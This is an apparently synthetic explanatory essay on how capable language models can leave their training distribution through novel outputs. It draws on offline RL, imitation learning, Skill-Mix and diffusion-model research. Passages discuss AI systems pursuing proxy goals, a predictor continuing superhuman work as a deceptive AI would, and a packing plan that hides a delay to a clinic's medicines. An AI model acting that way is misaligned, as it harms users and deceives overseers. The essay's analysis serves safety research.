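# Novel outputs from familiar prompts: when a capable AI model leaves its training distribution

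## The argument that broad training data makes new situations rare

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers train it on an immense body of examples, and its training distribution describes how likely different texts and situations are to occur among them. Training corrects the model's behaviour only on what the examples contain. In other cases, the model extends what it has learned, and nobody has checked the results. AI safety researchers care about this most when it affects a model's learned values, its dispositions to favour some outcomes and actions over others.

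Suppose a logistics clerk asks a capable AI model for a better algorithm for packing parcels into vans. Programmers have asked and answered that question in public for decades, so the request is ordinary. The model replies with a method that nobody has published and that packs the vans more tightly than any known one. Whether the model has left its training distribution depends on whether one judges by the familiar prompt or the new answer. The common reassurance that broad training data makes new situations rare is based on the prompt.

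### How developers train a model, and what can shift afterwards

Most of the training is pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Repeating this many times over internet-scale text produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of document but does not reliably follow instructions.

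Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers give it examples of good answers and also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a person, an automatic test or a second network scores the model's answers and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the reward. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a long essay on how much work remains in AI safety, attributes most of a language model's raw capabilities to pretraining and notes that RL's share is growing.

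RL researchers call the rule for choosing actions a policy and write it as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. In a language model, the policy is the network, the situation is the text so far, and each action is the next token. In the clerk's case, the request is part of s and the packing algorithm is a long sequence of actions.

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. *LUNA* (2023), a framework for analysing language models, gives the standard definition. For an input x and its right response y, a shift occurs if either p(x), the frequency of different inputs, or p(y | x), the link between an input and its right response, changes. If a spam filter trained on English mail starts receiving Portuguese mail, p(x) changes. If users start to regard as spam a kind of newsletter they used to welcome,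 p(y | x) changes even though the mail is the same. Machine learning ordinarily assumes that future data will be like the training data, and networks can perform poorly when it isn't.

### The worry drawn from evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligent AI built with present methods would cause human extinction. Part of their case is an analogy with human evolution, which *IABIED Book Review*, an essay that weighs the book against its critics, sets out at length. Natural selection shaped humans by one criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success in passing on genes. Humans came to like sweet food, desire sex and love their families because these traits tended to go with fitness in the ancestral environment. That environment has changed, and people now eat sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories,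 and have sex with contraception. They kept pursuing sweetness and sex even after they learned what natural selection had favoured.

In 2022, researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it earned reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran to the end and rarely got the coin. "Go to the coin" and "go to the end" had earned identical rewards throughout training, so nothing in training favoured one over the other. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that two neural networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and therefore behave differently on other inputs.

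Yudkowsky and Soares apply the analogy to an imaginary chatbot, Mink, whose makers train it to delight and retain paying users. Training leaves Mink with some inner preference that delighted users happen to satisfy. Once Mink is more powerful, strings of nonsense might satisfy that preference better, much as sucralose satisfies a taste for sugar. Users never typed such strings during training, so training never discouraged a liking for them.

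Quintin Pope thinks the evolution analogy misdescribes the human case. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he argues that people learn throughout their lives from reward signals and prediction errors, so a modern human is a new system trained on modern data. The human case would resemble an AI that fails after deployment only if an ancestral human walked into a supermarket. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope also replies to Yudkowsky's example of ice cream. Natural selection could not penalize a craving for ice cream because there was none in the ancestral environment, whereas developers can penalize behaviour they do not want.

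The reviewer of the book finds the analogy more apt than Pope does. In a common form of post-training, developers fit a reward function to human judgements before training the model against it, somewhat as a genome fixes an animal's drives before the animal starts to learn. Pope's point about penalties also depends on how broad the training data is, because developers can penalize only what turns up in training or what they think to put there.

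### The coverage argument

A different optimistic reply can accept the analogy in full and deny that the change of environment ever arrives. It has three steps:

1. Learned values fail mainly on unfamiliar inputs, that is, inputs unlike those in training.
2. Pretraining covers an enormous range of inputs.
3. So a deployed language model rarely meets a truly unfamiliar input.

Steps 1 and 3 together imply that a language model's values will rarely fail in use. The arithmetic is simple:

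P(failure) = P(failure | familiar input) × P(familiar input) + P(failure | unfamiliar input) × P(unfamiliar input)

Step 1 makes the first product small, and step 3 makes the second small. Suppose that one request in a thousand is unfamiliar and that the model's values fail on half of those. The second product is then one failure in two thousand requests. That rate is low, but a service that answers a million requests a day would produce five hundred such failures, and nothing in the argument limits how bad each one might be.

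Nobody seems to have published these three steps as a single argument. They are more of a background assumption, parts of which appear in writing with other aims. The closest is *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, which holds that a broad mixture of training data can make many target domains "less exotic", because the model may already have seen similar language, code or patterns of reasoning. Older tests of unfamiliarity used categories absent from the training set, such as an animal the classifier had never seen. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, goes further by arguing that with web-scale data, the boundary of the training distribution becomes ill-defined and nobody can verify that a category is absent.

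Pope doesn't argue that broad training data makes new situations rare, although he might seem to when he notes that developers train language models on "an enormous variety of content from the internet". His point is that further training data will probably not wreck the techniques that make models behave as intended. If any given portion of the data were likely to do so, he reasons, those techniques would already fail on current models. This argument is about the effects of training, not about what a finished model meets in use. Pope also expects that models will find it hard to extend their competence to a new domain without gathering data from it, which gives little reason to think that pretraining already covers everything.

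### How far pretraining covers what matters

The breadth of pretraining helps a model's values only if the values come from pretraining. *Alignment will happen by default*, an optimistic essay, asserts that they largely do, because models learn what is good and bad from pretraining and later training quickly pushes them towards the good. There is decent support for the claim that models learn what is good and bad. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* says language models have been better than people at answering questions about human values since around GPT-4 (2023), and a commenter on *Sharp left turn discourse* reports that leading models seem to understand people as well as other people do. But *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* also distinguishes understanding values from caring about them, and says the danger of extinction comes from an AI that understands perfectly well that humans want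 to live and is indifferent to it. A model can learn about human values from broad pretraining data but get its disposition to act on them from much narrower post-training.

The gap between the two ranges is large enough for engineers to exploit. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) compares the probability that a base model gives a passage with the probability given by a copy further trained on a specific kind of text. The passage counts as foreign to the copy unless the copy gives it a clearly higher probability, even if the base model was trained on plenty of similar text. The paper concludes that "in-distribution" needs a new definition now that base models have such broad knowledge. This is a problem for the coverage argument because an input can be familiar to the base model but unfamiliar relative to the training that shaped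 the assistant's conduct.

RL widens the gap. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* and the discussion beneath it attribute part of the recent optimism about alignment to the expectation that models will get their abilities largely from a generalized imitation of people. One participant concedes that this reason for optimism weakens as RL becomes more important.

Other writers doubt step 3 directly. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, calls them "fundamentally bounded by their training data" and lists domain shifts, rare cases and adversarial inputs as remaining causes of confident errors. Adversarial inputs are especially important because "rarely" in step 3 describes ordinary users, and an attacker can search for a strange prompt that works and then send only that. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that the task rule, prompt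 style, tools or safety policy can change after pretraining, however much text the model was trained on. Outsiders can seldom check what the training data cover, since, as *LUNA* notes, the data are often either inaccessible or too large to explore.

Despite these problems, the argument is reasonable as a claim about inputs alone. Familiarity comes in degrees, and *Broadening the training set for alignment* calls the usual split of test cases into familiar and unfamiliar too coarse. A model trained on more text has plausibly seen something closer to any given input than a model trained on less. The paper proposes that developers broaden the training set on purpose, which treats coverage as something to build. CoinRun is an encouraging precedent, because placing the coin at random during training helps the agent learn to go to the coin.

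### When the model supplies the novelty

The clerk's request exposes a different weakness, in step 1. That step sorts situations by their inputs, and the clerk's input is very familiar, but the algorithm the model produced is new. Suppose the algorithm packs vans so tightly because it treats the order of deliveries as free to change, so a clinic's medicines go out last every day. Training may well have taught the model to object when someone describes a plan as delaying medicine. The familiarity of the prompt does not show whether the model would also object when the delay is hidden in a method nobody has seen before.

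Mink's nonsense strings are like this too. They are unfamiliar inputs, so step 1 applies to them, but Mink receives them because Mink arranges to. How often ordinary users type such strings is therefore a poor guide to how often Mink encounters them.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* describes a statistical version of the problem. A system that chooses plans by their predicted value relies on predictions that are least accurate far from its training data. The space of possible plans is vast and mostly far from that data, so the system will badly overrate some plans, and a search for the highest prediction tends to find them. This can happen even when the request is routine. The essay treats the problem as solvable, because a careful planner subtracts a margin for its own uncertainty, such as five standard deviations, before comparing plans. Current language models mostly have no explicit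 planning loop, but according to the essay they have probably learned a normal caution about the unknown from people. The remedy requires the system to notice when its own plan is unfamiliar, and the coverage argument provides no such check on outputs.

Much practical safety work depends on which account is closer to the truth. Out-of-distribution detectors flag unfamiliar inputs for closer scrutiny, so they would flag nothing in the clerk's conversation. Developers who test a model on a large sample of realistic prompts learn how it behaves on such prompts at its present level of ability, but the results apply to a more capable successor only if its answers resemble the ones they examined. The two accounts also imply different trends. If novelty comes from inputs, each broader training set should leave fewer surprises. If capable models generate it themselves, a better model will give stranger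 answers to the same questions, and the risk could rise even if the prompts don't change, especially if, as some researchers claim, capabilities generalize further than alignment does.

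## Novelty in what a model reads and in what it writes

The clerk's request and the model's reply need separate measures of novelty. Let p(x) be the probability of an input x in the training data, and p(y | x) the probability that a response y follows x there. An input is novel when p(x) is zero or close to it, and a response is novel when p(y | x) is, even if x itself is common. Requests for a better way to pack vans are fairly common in the training data, but the algorithm that the model wrote has a p(y | x) of about zero.

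Input shift is a change in p(x), the first of the two shifts in the standard definition. Output novelty is a change in the model's own distribution over answers, π(y | x), which now favours replies that the training data almost never paired with such a request. This differs from the second shift, a change in the right answer to x, because what counts as a good reply to the clerk has not changed, and a tight packing would have been a good reply before anyone thought of it.

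### Unfamiliar states and unfamiliar actions

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have worked with this distinction for years. In ordinary RL, an agent tries an action and sees the reward. In offline RL, it must learn a policy from a fixed record of earlier attempts, such as logs of human driving, without trying anything itself. The rule that produced the record is called the behaviour policy, β(a | s).

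Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, define both kinds of novelty ("OOD" is short for out-of-distribution). A state is unfamiliar if the learned policy can reach it in use but it is missing from the dataset. An action is unfamiliar if the behaviour policy would not take it in the current state. An action can therefore be common in the dataset but unfamiliar in a particular state, a point that *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (2025) stresses. For example, hard braking is common in driving logs, but hardly ever happens on an empty motorway.

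Mao and colleagues define unfamiliar actions only for states that are in the data. The same restriction makes sense for language models, because if p(x) is zero for a prompt x, there are no recorded responses to compare a new response with.

Unfamiliar actions also cause trouble earlier than unfamiliar states. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the usual way of training a value estimate constantly evaluates it on unfamiliar actions but never on unfamiliar states. Unfamiliar states become a problem later, when the finished policy starts to act.

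### How a learner comes to prefer what it knows least about

Many offline methods learn an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on, with later rewards counting a little less. Each record has the form (s, a, r, s′): the agent was in s, did a, received reward r and arrived in s′. For each record, training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

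r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts the future.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed that this procedure can go badly wrong on a fixed dataset and named the problem extrapolation error. It builds up in five steps:

1. The maximum covers every action available in s′, including those that nobody took there. For these, the network can only extrapolate from other records.
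2. Some of its guesses are too high and some too low. Taking the maximum tends to pick out the ones that are too high.
3. The inflated guess enters the target for (s, a). The error therefore spreads back to an action that the data does contain, and from there to the states before it.
4. Training also pushes the policy towards actions with a high Q, so the policy learns to choose the overrated action.
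5. The agent never takes that action during training, so no disappointing reward ever brings the estimate down.

Suppose two recorded actions in s′ are worth 5 and 6, and a third, untried action is worth 2. If the network estimates the third at 9, then with r = 1 and γ = 0.9 the target is 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 instead of the correct 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. The learner now overrates the action that led to s′ and, once in s′, picks the worst action.

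The fifth step is specific to offline learning. In ordinary RL, the agent would try the overrated action, receive less reward than it expected and lower its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that overrating actions can help in ordinary RL, because it leads the agent to explore what it knows little about.

An offline learner was trained on three datasets of about a million steps each from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In all three cases, it did much worse than the agent that had collected the data. In one test, two agents learned simultaneously from identical data using the same algorithm, but only one of them chose the actions recorded in that data. The other did far worse in every trial. In another test, the data came from a trained expert. The learner soon began choosing actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn the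 task.

More data does not necessarily help. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated running robot on expert data. It earned negative total reward, while its value estimates were very large and positive. Larger datasets did not close the gap between the estimates and the actual reward.

The obvious remedy is to keep the learner close to the recorded behaviour. Fujimoto and colleagues did this with a second network that proposes only actions like those in the data. But if the recorded behaviour was close to random, a policy that must resemble it will be too. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues therefore let the learner choose freely among all actions whose probability under the behaviour policy was at least some threshold. Another approach is to subtract a margin from uncertain value estimates. The tutorial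 *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) covers both approaches and adds that ordinary algorithms work reasonably well on some datasets without any remedy.

A chatbot does not usually choose its words by comparing Q-values, so the five steps don't apply to it directly. A similar problem arises in post-training, where a reward model (a network trained to predict human ratings) has to score answers unlike any that people rated. The robot experiments also matter for the coverage argument, because the training went wrong only on states that were in the data, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would have flagged none of them.

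### Why "no text contains it" proves little

A probability threshold is harder to set for a language model than for a robot, because the model gives every possible token some probability and the probability of a long answer is the product of hundreds of these. Nearly everything a model writes would count as novel if the only test were whether the answer appears in the training data.

The unit for this calculation is the nat. A token with probability p costs −ln p nats, so a token with probability 1/e, or about 37%, costs exactly 1. Assume that a model's answers cost 1 nat per token on average. A particular 500-token answer then has probability

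e^−500 ≈ 10^−217.

Suppose the training data holds 100 trillion tokens and, generously, that every position was a fresh chance to write this answer to this prompt. The expected number of copies is still about 10^−203. Halving the assumed surprisal per token would raise that to around 10^−95, which is still negligible. At 1 nat per token, even a passage of about 33 tokens, a sentence or two, would be unlikely to appear in the data. The exceptions are short answers and passages the model has memorized, such as a famous speech, where each token has almost no surprisal.

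So almost every paragraph is a new string, whether it describes a scientific breakthrough or is a dull summary of a meeting, and whether a person or an AI model wrote it.

One could instead ask whether an answer lies between known examples or beyond them. The region between the examples is their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A common belief is that neural networks do well inside the hull of their training data, where they interpolate, and badly outside it, where they extrapolate.

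Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new sample almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training data. They rely partly on a theorem about N points drawn at random from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point lands in the hull of the others goes to 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if it is smaller. The theorem concerns the limit of large d, but at d = 100 this threshold is already about 11 trillion points. The threshold is so high because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface. In 100 dimensions, more than 99.99% of the volume lies in the outer tenth of the radius, so hardly any sample has others on every side of it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also concludes that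 high-dimensional learning requires extrapolation, even when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

Photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, but Balestriero and colleagues found that this does not by itself keep new points inside the hull of the old ones. Even a one-dimensional curve can wind through so many dimensions that new points on it fall outside. They also checked the internal representations of an image network, which describe each picture with 512 numbers. When they used ten of these numbers, picked at random, about 90% of the test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, lay inside the hull of the training images, but only about 1% did when they used thirty.

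Those test images came from the same source as the training images, and networks classify such images well. Being outside the hull is therefore not a sign of distribution shift, and Balestriero and colleagues conclude that it does not predict failure either. Their experiments used images and synthetic points, but the representations inside language models have far more than 100 dimensions, so the result probably applies to text as well. If so, language models are not mere interpolators in the geometric sense, and an answer that no blend of training examples would produce is not enough to show that a model has left its training distribution.

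### Four senses of a new answer

An answer is new only in relation to some collection or standard, and people who disagree about whether a model has produced something novel are often comparing it with different ones. Four of them matter here:

1. A new string. No existing text contains this exact sequence of tokens.
2. An answer unlikely under the base model. Given the same prompt, the base model gives it far less probability than its own typical answers of that length.
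3. An idea new to humanity. Nobody has had the thought before, however it is worded.
4. An answer unlike the examples that shaped the model's values. Nothing similar was among the examples from which the model learned which outcomes and actions to favour.

They come apart as soon as one applies them to particular cases:

| | New string | Unlikely under the base model | Idea new to humanity | Unlike the examples that shaped its values |
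|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new sonnet | Yes | No | Rarely | No |
| A new proof by a standard method | Yes | Hardly | The theorem perhaps, the method no | Probably not |
| An unheard-of business strategy | Yes | Perhaps only in a few words | Yes | Quite possibly |
| A random string of tokens | Yes | Extremely | No | Yes, but it contains no plan |

The sonnet is new only in its wording. Fourteen rhyming lines about falling leaves would be quite ordinary output from a base model prompted for a poem about autumn, and developers score many poems in post-training. The proof can establish something nobody knew, but an experienced mathematician would have expected each step. Writing it also gives the model few chances to act badly, since most proofs affect nobody until someone applies them.

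The random string is by far the least likely answer under the base model. If each token is drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000, its negative log-probability is at least 11.5 nats on average, however the base model spreads its probability. For 500 such tokens, the average total is at least 5,750 nats, compared with 500 for an ordinary answer, yet the string contains no idea. Low probability under the base model therefore detects gibberish much more readily than insight. The probability also depends on the prompt, just as whether an action is unfamiliar depends on the state. If the user asked for random characters, gibberish would be the expected reply.

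The business strategy is the hard case. It can be entirely new to the world and still have nearly the same total surprisal under the base model as a routine answer, because the original part can be a very small share of the text. Suppose 495 of its 500 tokens have the usual surprisal of 1 nat, and the five where the plan takes its unexpected turn have 8 nats each. The total is 535 nats, only 7% more than for a routine answer, and a slightly flowery sonnet could have the same total. KL divergence has the same weakness as a measure of novelty, because it averages the gap between two models' log-probabilities.

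An answer can also be unlike anything in the value-shaping examples without being original. Pretraining data contain many old confidence tricks, and a base model asked about one could describe it fluently. If no post-training example involved anything like it, the assistant's disposition to refuse to carry it out, or to warn the victim, depends on how well its training on other cases generalizes. A model relies on this generalization more often the more its values come from post-training, which covers a narrower range of examples than pretraining.

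This last sense matters most for the clerk's medicines and is the hardest to measure. Anyone with the base model can compute the probability it gives to an answer, and experts can search the literature for an idea. But to tell whether an answer resembles the examples used to train a model's values, a researcher would need those examples, which developers seldom publish, and a measure of similarity that treats a disguised delay to medicine as close to an open one.

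### A model reads what it has just written

A language model writes a token, appends it to the text and reads the whole text again to choose the next one, so its output becomes part of its input. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) describes this in reinforcement learning terms, with each appended token producing a new state. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of a text that somebody else wrote, but when it answers a user, it continues a text that it partly wrote itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

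A model's novel output therefore becomes novel input within a single answer. Suppose that in its third sentence, the clerk's model proposes treating the order of deliveries as free to change. From then on, it is continuing a document that contains this proposal. Although the clerk's question was common, it is uncommon for that question to be followed by half of an unpublished algorithm. The same mechanism exists in offline RL, where Mao and colleagues list unfamiliar actions among the causes of unfamiliar states, along with chance and outside disturbances such as wind. The effect within one answer is a small case of self-generated distribution shift, in which a system's own discoveries and actions change its situation.

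Theorists of imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert from recorded examples, have worked out how costly this can be. Pretraining is a kind of imitation learning with human writers as the experts. Let ε be the learner's chance of a mistake at each step, measured in the situations the expert visits, and let T be the number of steps. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, one would expect Tε of them in total. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out a bound that grows with the square of T. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the learner's expected total cost J(π) satisfies

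J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where π* is the expert. Some problems really do produce quadratic growth.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) contains a short informal argument that loss can grow with the square of the number of steps, T. If the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, the probability that its first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it incurs a loss of 1 on each of the T − t + 1 steps from t onward. For small ε, summing the expected loss over t gives about εT²/2. With T = 500 and ε = 0.0001, the expected loss is about 12, roughly 250 times the 0.05 expected from independent mistakes.

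The extra cost depends on how hard it is to recover from the learner's mistakes. Ross and colleagues prove that it is at most uTε if the expert, taking over after any one mistake, could finish at an extra cost of no more than u. When u stays small as T grows, the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. But ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself creates. To make that rate small, they proposed an algorithm, DAgger, in which the learner acts, the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the right action, and training repeats on the enlarged dataset. DAgger beat earlier methods at a kart-racing game and at Super Mario Bros.

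Later theory makes the T² bound look less inevitable for language models. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied learners that train with the logarithmic loss, as language models do in pretraining, and use the same network at every step. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's grows only linearly with length, even when the learner cannot query the expert. Human writers vary more, since two people will continue the same sentence differently. Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can be unavoidable with such experts, unless a condition similar to recoverability holds. In their small experiments with text generation, the imitator's performance was largely independent of length, although they call these results more nuanced than those from games and simulated robots.

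Arora and colleagues found that error grew nearly quadratically with length in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on continuations of up to 512 tokens. In place of a human expert, they used another copy of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia text, so they measured how far one small model drifts from another. This is weak evidence about today's models, which write long documents without falling into repetition.

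In these theorems, a mistake can simply be a step that the expert would not take, and a better packing algorithm consists of such steps. The bounds therefore don't determine whether the clerk gets a good answer. As in the theorems, though, an unusual step leaves the model in situations that the training data did not illustrate. Post-training with RL narrows this gap by scoring answers that the model wrote itself. But those answers are only the kinds of text that the model could write at the time, which may not have included anything like the new algorithm.

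## How a model trained on human text produces things nobody wrote

A model trained on existing text can come up with an unpublished van-packing algorithm in several ways. It can combine familiar techniques in an arrangement nobody has tried. Learning to predict text may also give it abilities that the text's writers lacked. Or developers can have it generate thousands of candidate algorithms, keep those that pack the vans most tightly, and train it further on them.

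### Familiar parts in new combinations

Suppose a language model has learned 1,000 separate skills, such as using a metaphor or sorting a list. The number of different sets of five skills is

(1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 trillion.

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) estimates that RedPajama, a public collection of the kind of text developers use to pretrain models, contains at most about 50 billion sentences. Even if each sentence displayed a different set of five skills, the collection would cover only 0.6% of the possible sets. A model that could use any five of its skills together could therefore produce far more new combinations than ones found in the collection.

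Yu and colleagues tested whether models can do this. They collected 101 language skills, each with an entry or listing in Wikipedia, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each prompt they drew k skills and one topic at random, and the model had to write a sensible passage about the topic that used all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences. One prompt asked for two sentences about sewing that contained a metaphor, a red herring and a modus ponens (an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; hence Q"). A language model then graded the passage. The researchers took more than seven minutes per prompt when they tried the test themselves with four skills.

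GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, earned full marks on 36% of prompts with five skills and 29% with six, counting the best of three attempts at each. GPT-3.5 earned full marks on 4% of prompts with five skills. When Yu and colleagues removed 17 common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the passage mentioned it by name, GPT-4's rates fell to 12% and 8%.

They also estimated how many of these combinations the training data could contain. Let p_s be the average chance that a sentence shows a given skill, p_t the chance that it is about a given topic, and L the number of sentences. If skills occur independently, the expected number of sentences that combine k particular skills with one topic is p_s^k × p_t × L. For five skills, their upper estimates give

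0.0144^5 × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.07,

and for six skills about 0.001. So at most 7% or so of the five-skill prompts had a counterpart in the data, whereas GPT-4 succeeded on 12%. Yu and colleagues conclude that more than a third of its successes were combinations it had never seen. With six skills, nearly all of them must have been.

The five-skill result is fragile because it depends on at most 100 prompts, GPT-4 graded its own answers, and the researchers could confirm independence only for pairs of skills. The six-skill result has a much wider margin. Models have also improved a great deal since 2023. The test drew on a theory by Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal, which predicts that the number of skills a model can combine roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in scale.

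### How image models build new pictures from old patches

Researchers cannot yet trace how a language model combines skills, but Kamb and Ganguli did something close to this for a class of image generators in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024). Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to pictures and having a network learn to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps.

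A network that learned this task perfectly could only reproduce its training pictures. At each step, the ideal update pulls the noisy image towards every training picture, weighted by how likely that picture is to be the source. As the image gets closer to one picture, that picture's weight grows, which pulls the image closer still, until the two match. Any originality must therefore come from the network falling short of its training objective.

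Kamb and Ganguli trace the failure to two properties of convolutional networks. The output at each pixel depends only on a small window around it, so distant parts of an image can end up resembling different training pictures. The network also applies the same rule at every position, so it can copy a training patch to a different place in the image. The resulting image is a mosaic of patches like those in the training pictures, but as a whole it resembles none of them.

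Their simplest example has a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. With a window of 3 × 3 pixels, the theory allows any image in which each pixel has the majority colour of the 3 × 3 square around it. This includes images with black and white stripes at least two pixels wide, but not a single black pixel on white. The number of new images the theory allows from these two grows exponentially with image size.

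The theory also predicts individual pictures. Given the same starting noise as a trained network, it reproduced the network's output with a median r² (the share of variation explained) of 0.94 to 0.96 on four sets of small images, for the best-matched network on each. Only the size of the window at each step was fitted. The theory also reproduced the network's mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the late steps, the window is less than about five pixels wide, so each leg forms without any information about how many legs there are elsewhere.

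Language models use attention, which lets distant parts of the input influence each other, and the theory is less accurate for networks that use it. For an image network with attention, the theory's median r² fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a theory that the network only memorizes. These networks often seemed to form a coherent object from the mosaic. The result therefore doesn't explain how a language model might write a new algorithm, but it is an example of how a system can produce things far from its training data using only familiar pieces.

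### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the skills of human writers don't limit what a model can learn from their text, which would allow it to do more than recombine those skills. A network does better in pretraining the more probability it gives to the actual next token, whatever process produced that token. Scientists writing a results section only have to record what their experiment showed, but predicting the same numbers before reading them would require knowing how the experiment would turn out.

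Yudkowsky gives the example of a hash, a code that a computer can easily calculate from a message but that nobody can feasibly turn back into the message. Someone making a web page that lists a hash followed by its message only has to do the easy calculation, but a perfect predictor would have to recover the message from the hash. Predicting a tired writer's mistake is also harder than making it, because the predictor has to work out which mistake that writer is likely to make. Yudkowsky concludes that the task language models are trained on is harder than being a human.

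That is correct about the task, but a model trained on a hard task may not learn to do it well. For example, a network won't learn to reverse a well-designed hash. It will spread its probability over many possible messages and incur a high loss on a tiny fraction of its data. It can do the same with several plausible results for an experiment. The argument removes one reason to expect pretraining to stop at human ability, but how far a particular model gets beyond that is an empirical question.

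Greater predictive ability also may not show in a model's ordinary answers. A model that could predict amateur chess games perfectly would continue an amateur's game with the amateur's blunders. It would produce better moves only if the prompt described a document in which better moves were likely to come next.

### What a predictor infers from a request for superhuman work

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) study such prompts in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They consider a model that only predicts which text would appear in the world, given the text so far. A developer could write the opening of a paper by an excellent scientist, and the model would continue with what such a scientist would probably write. This works well as long as a human could do the requested work.

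The difficulty starts when it isn't. The most probable explanation for a superhuman document may be that an AI system wrote it. By Bayes' rule,

P(AI | work) / P(human | work) = [P(work | AI) / P(work | human)] × [P(AI) / P(human)].

Suppose AI systems write one in a hundred papers on a subject, and an AI system is 10,000 times as likely as a person to produce work of the requested quality. The odds are then about 100 to 1 that an AI wrote the paper, and a good predictor will continue it as that AI would. If the AI systems capable of such work would probably be deceptive, the continuation may include a deception, even if the predictor has no hostile aim of its own. More ambitious requests make the problem worse, because AI's advantage over people grows with the quality requested.

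Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking the model for work at or slightly below the level of the best people, or describing circumstances in which a human author is more likely, such as a world where AI progress has stalled. The second approach depends on the model assigning a higher probability to those circumstances being real than to someone having invented them.

Post-training has changed how a deployed chatbot continues text, so it is no longer a pure predictor. But the clerk's model is still an AI system writing something no person has written. If post-training never covered such work, the model's answer may depend partly on what it learned in pretraining about AI systems that can do it. Many online texts discuss AI systems, and some describe systems that betray their users. It is unclear how strongly such texts influence trained assistants.

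### Generating many answers and keeping what works

An improbable good answer can still turn up if someone asks often enough. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of writing a valid algorithm, 5,000 attempts have about a 99% chance of producing at least one. This only helps if somebody can recognize the valid one. The clerk's problem is a good candidate because a program can measure how tightly an algorithm packs a van.

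Developers can also train the model on its successes. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program marks each answer right or wrong to set the reward. Systems that play games against themselves also train on their own successes. Each round of selection moves the model away from its base model, and KL divergence measures how far. Researchers disagree about whether this training takes a model beyond what its base model could do or only makes rare successes frequent, an effect they call sharpening.

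The main evidence for sharpening comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images, mostly using models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k answers is right. If each answer has an independent chance q of being right, then

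pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt (q = 1%), it has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Pass@1 therefore indicates how reliably the model solves the problem, while pass@k at large k indicates whether it can solve it at all.

The RL-trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark of technical questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at k = 128. In a separate experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 during RL, while pass@256 fell. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, the base model solved nearly all the problems that its RL-trained version solved.

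Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and on 24 of those it had reasoned correctly at least once.

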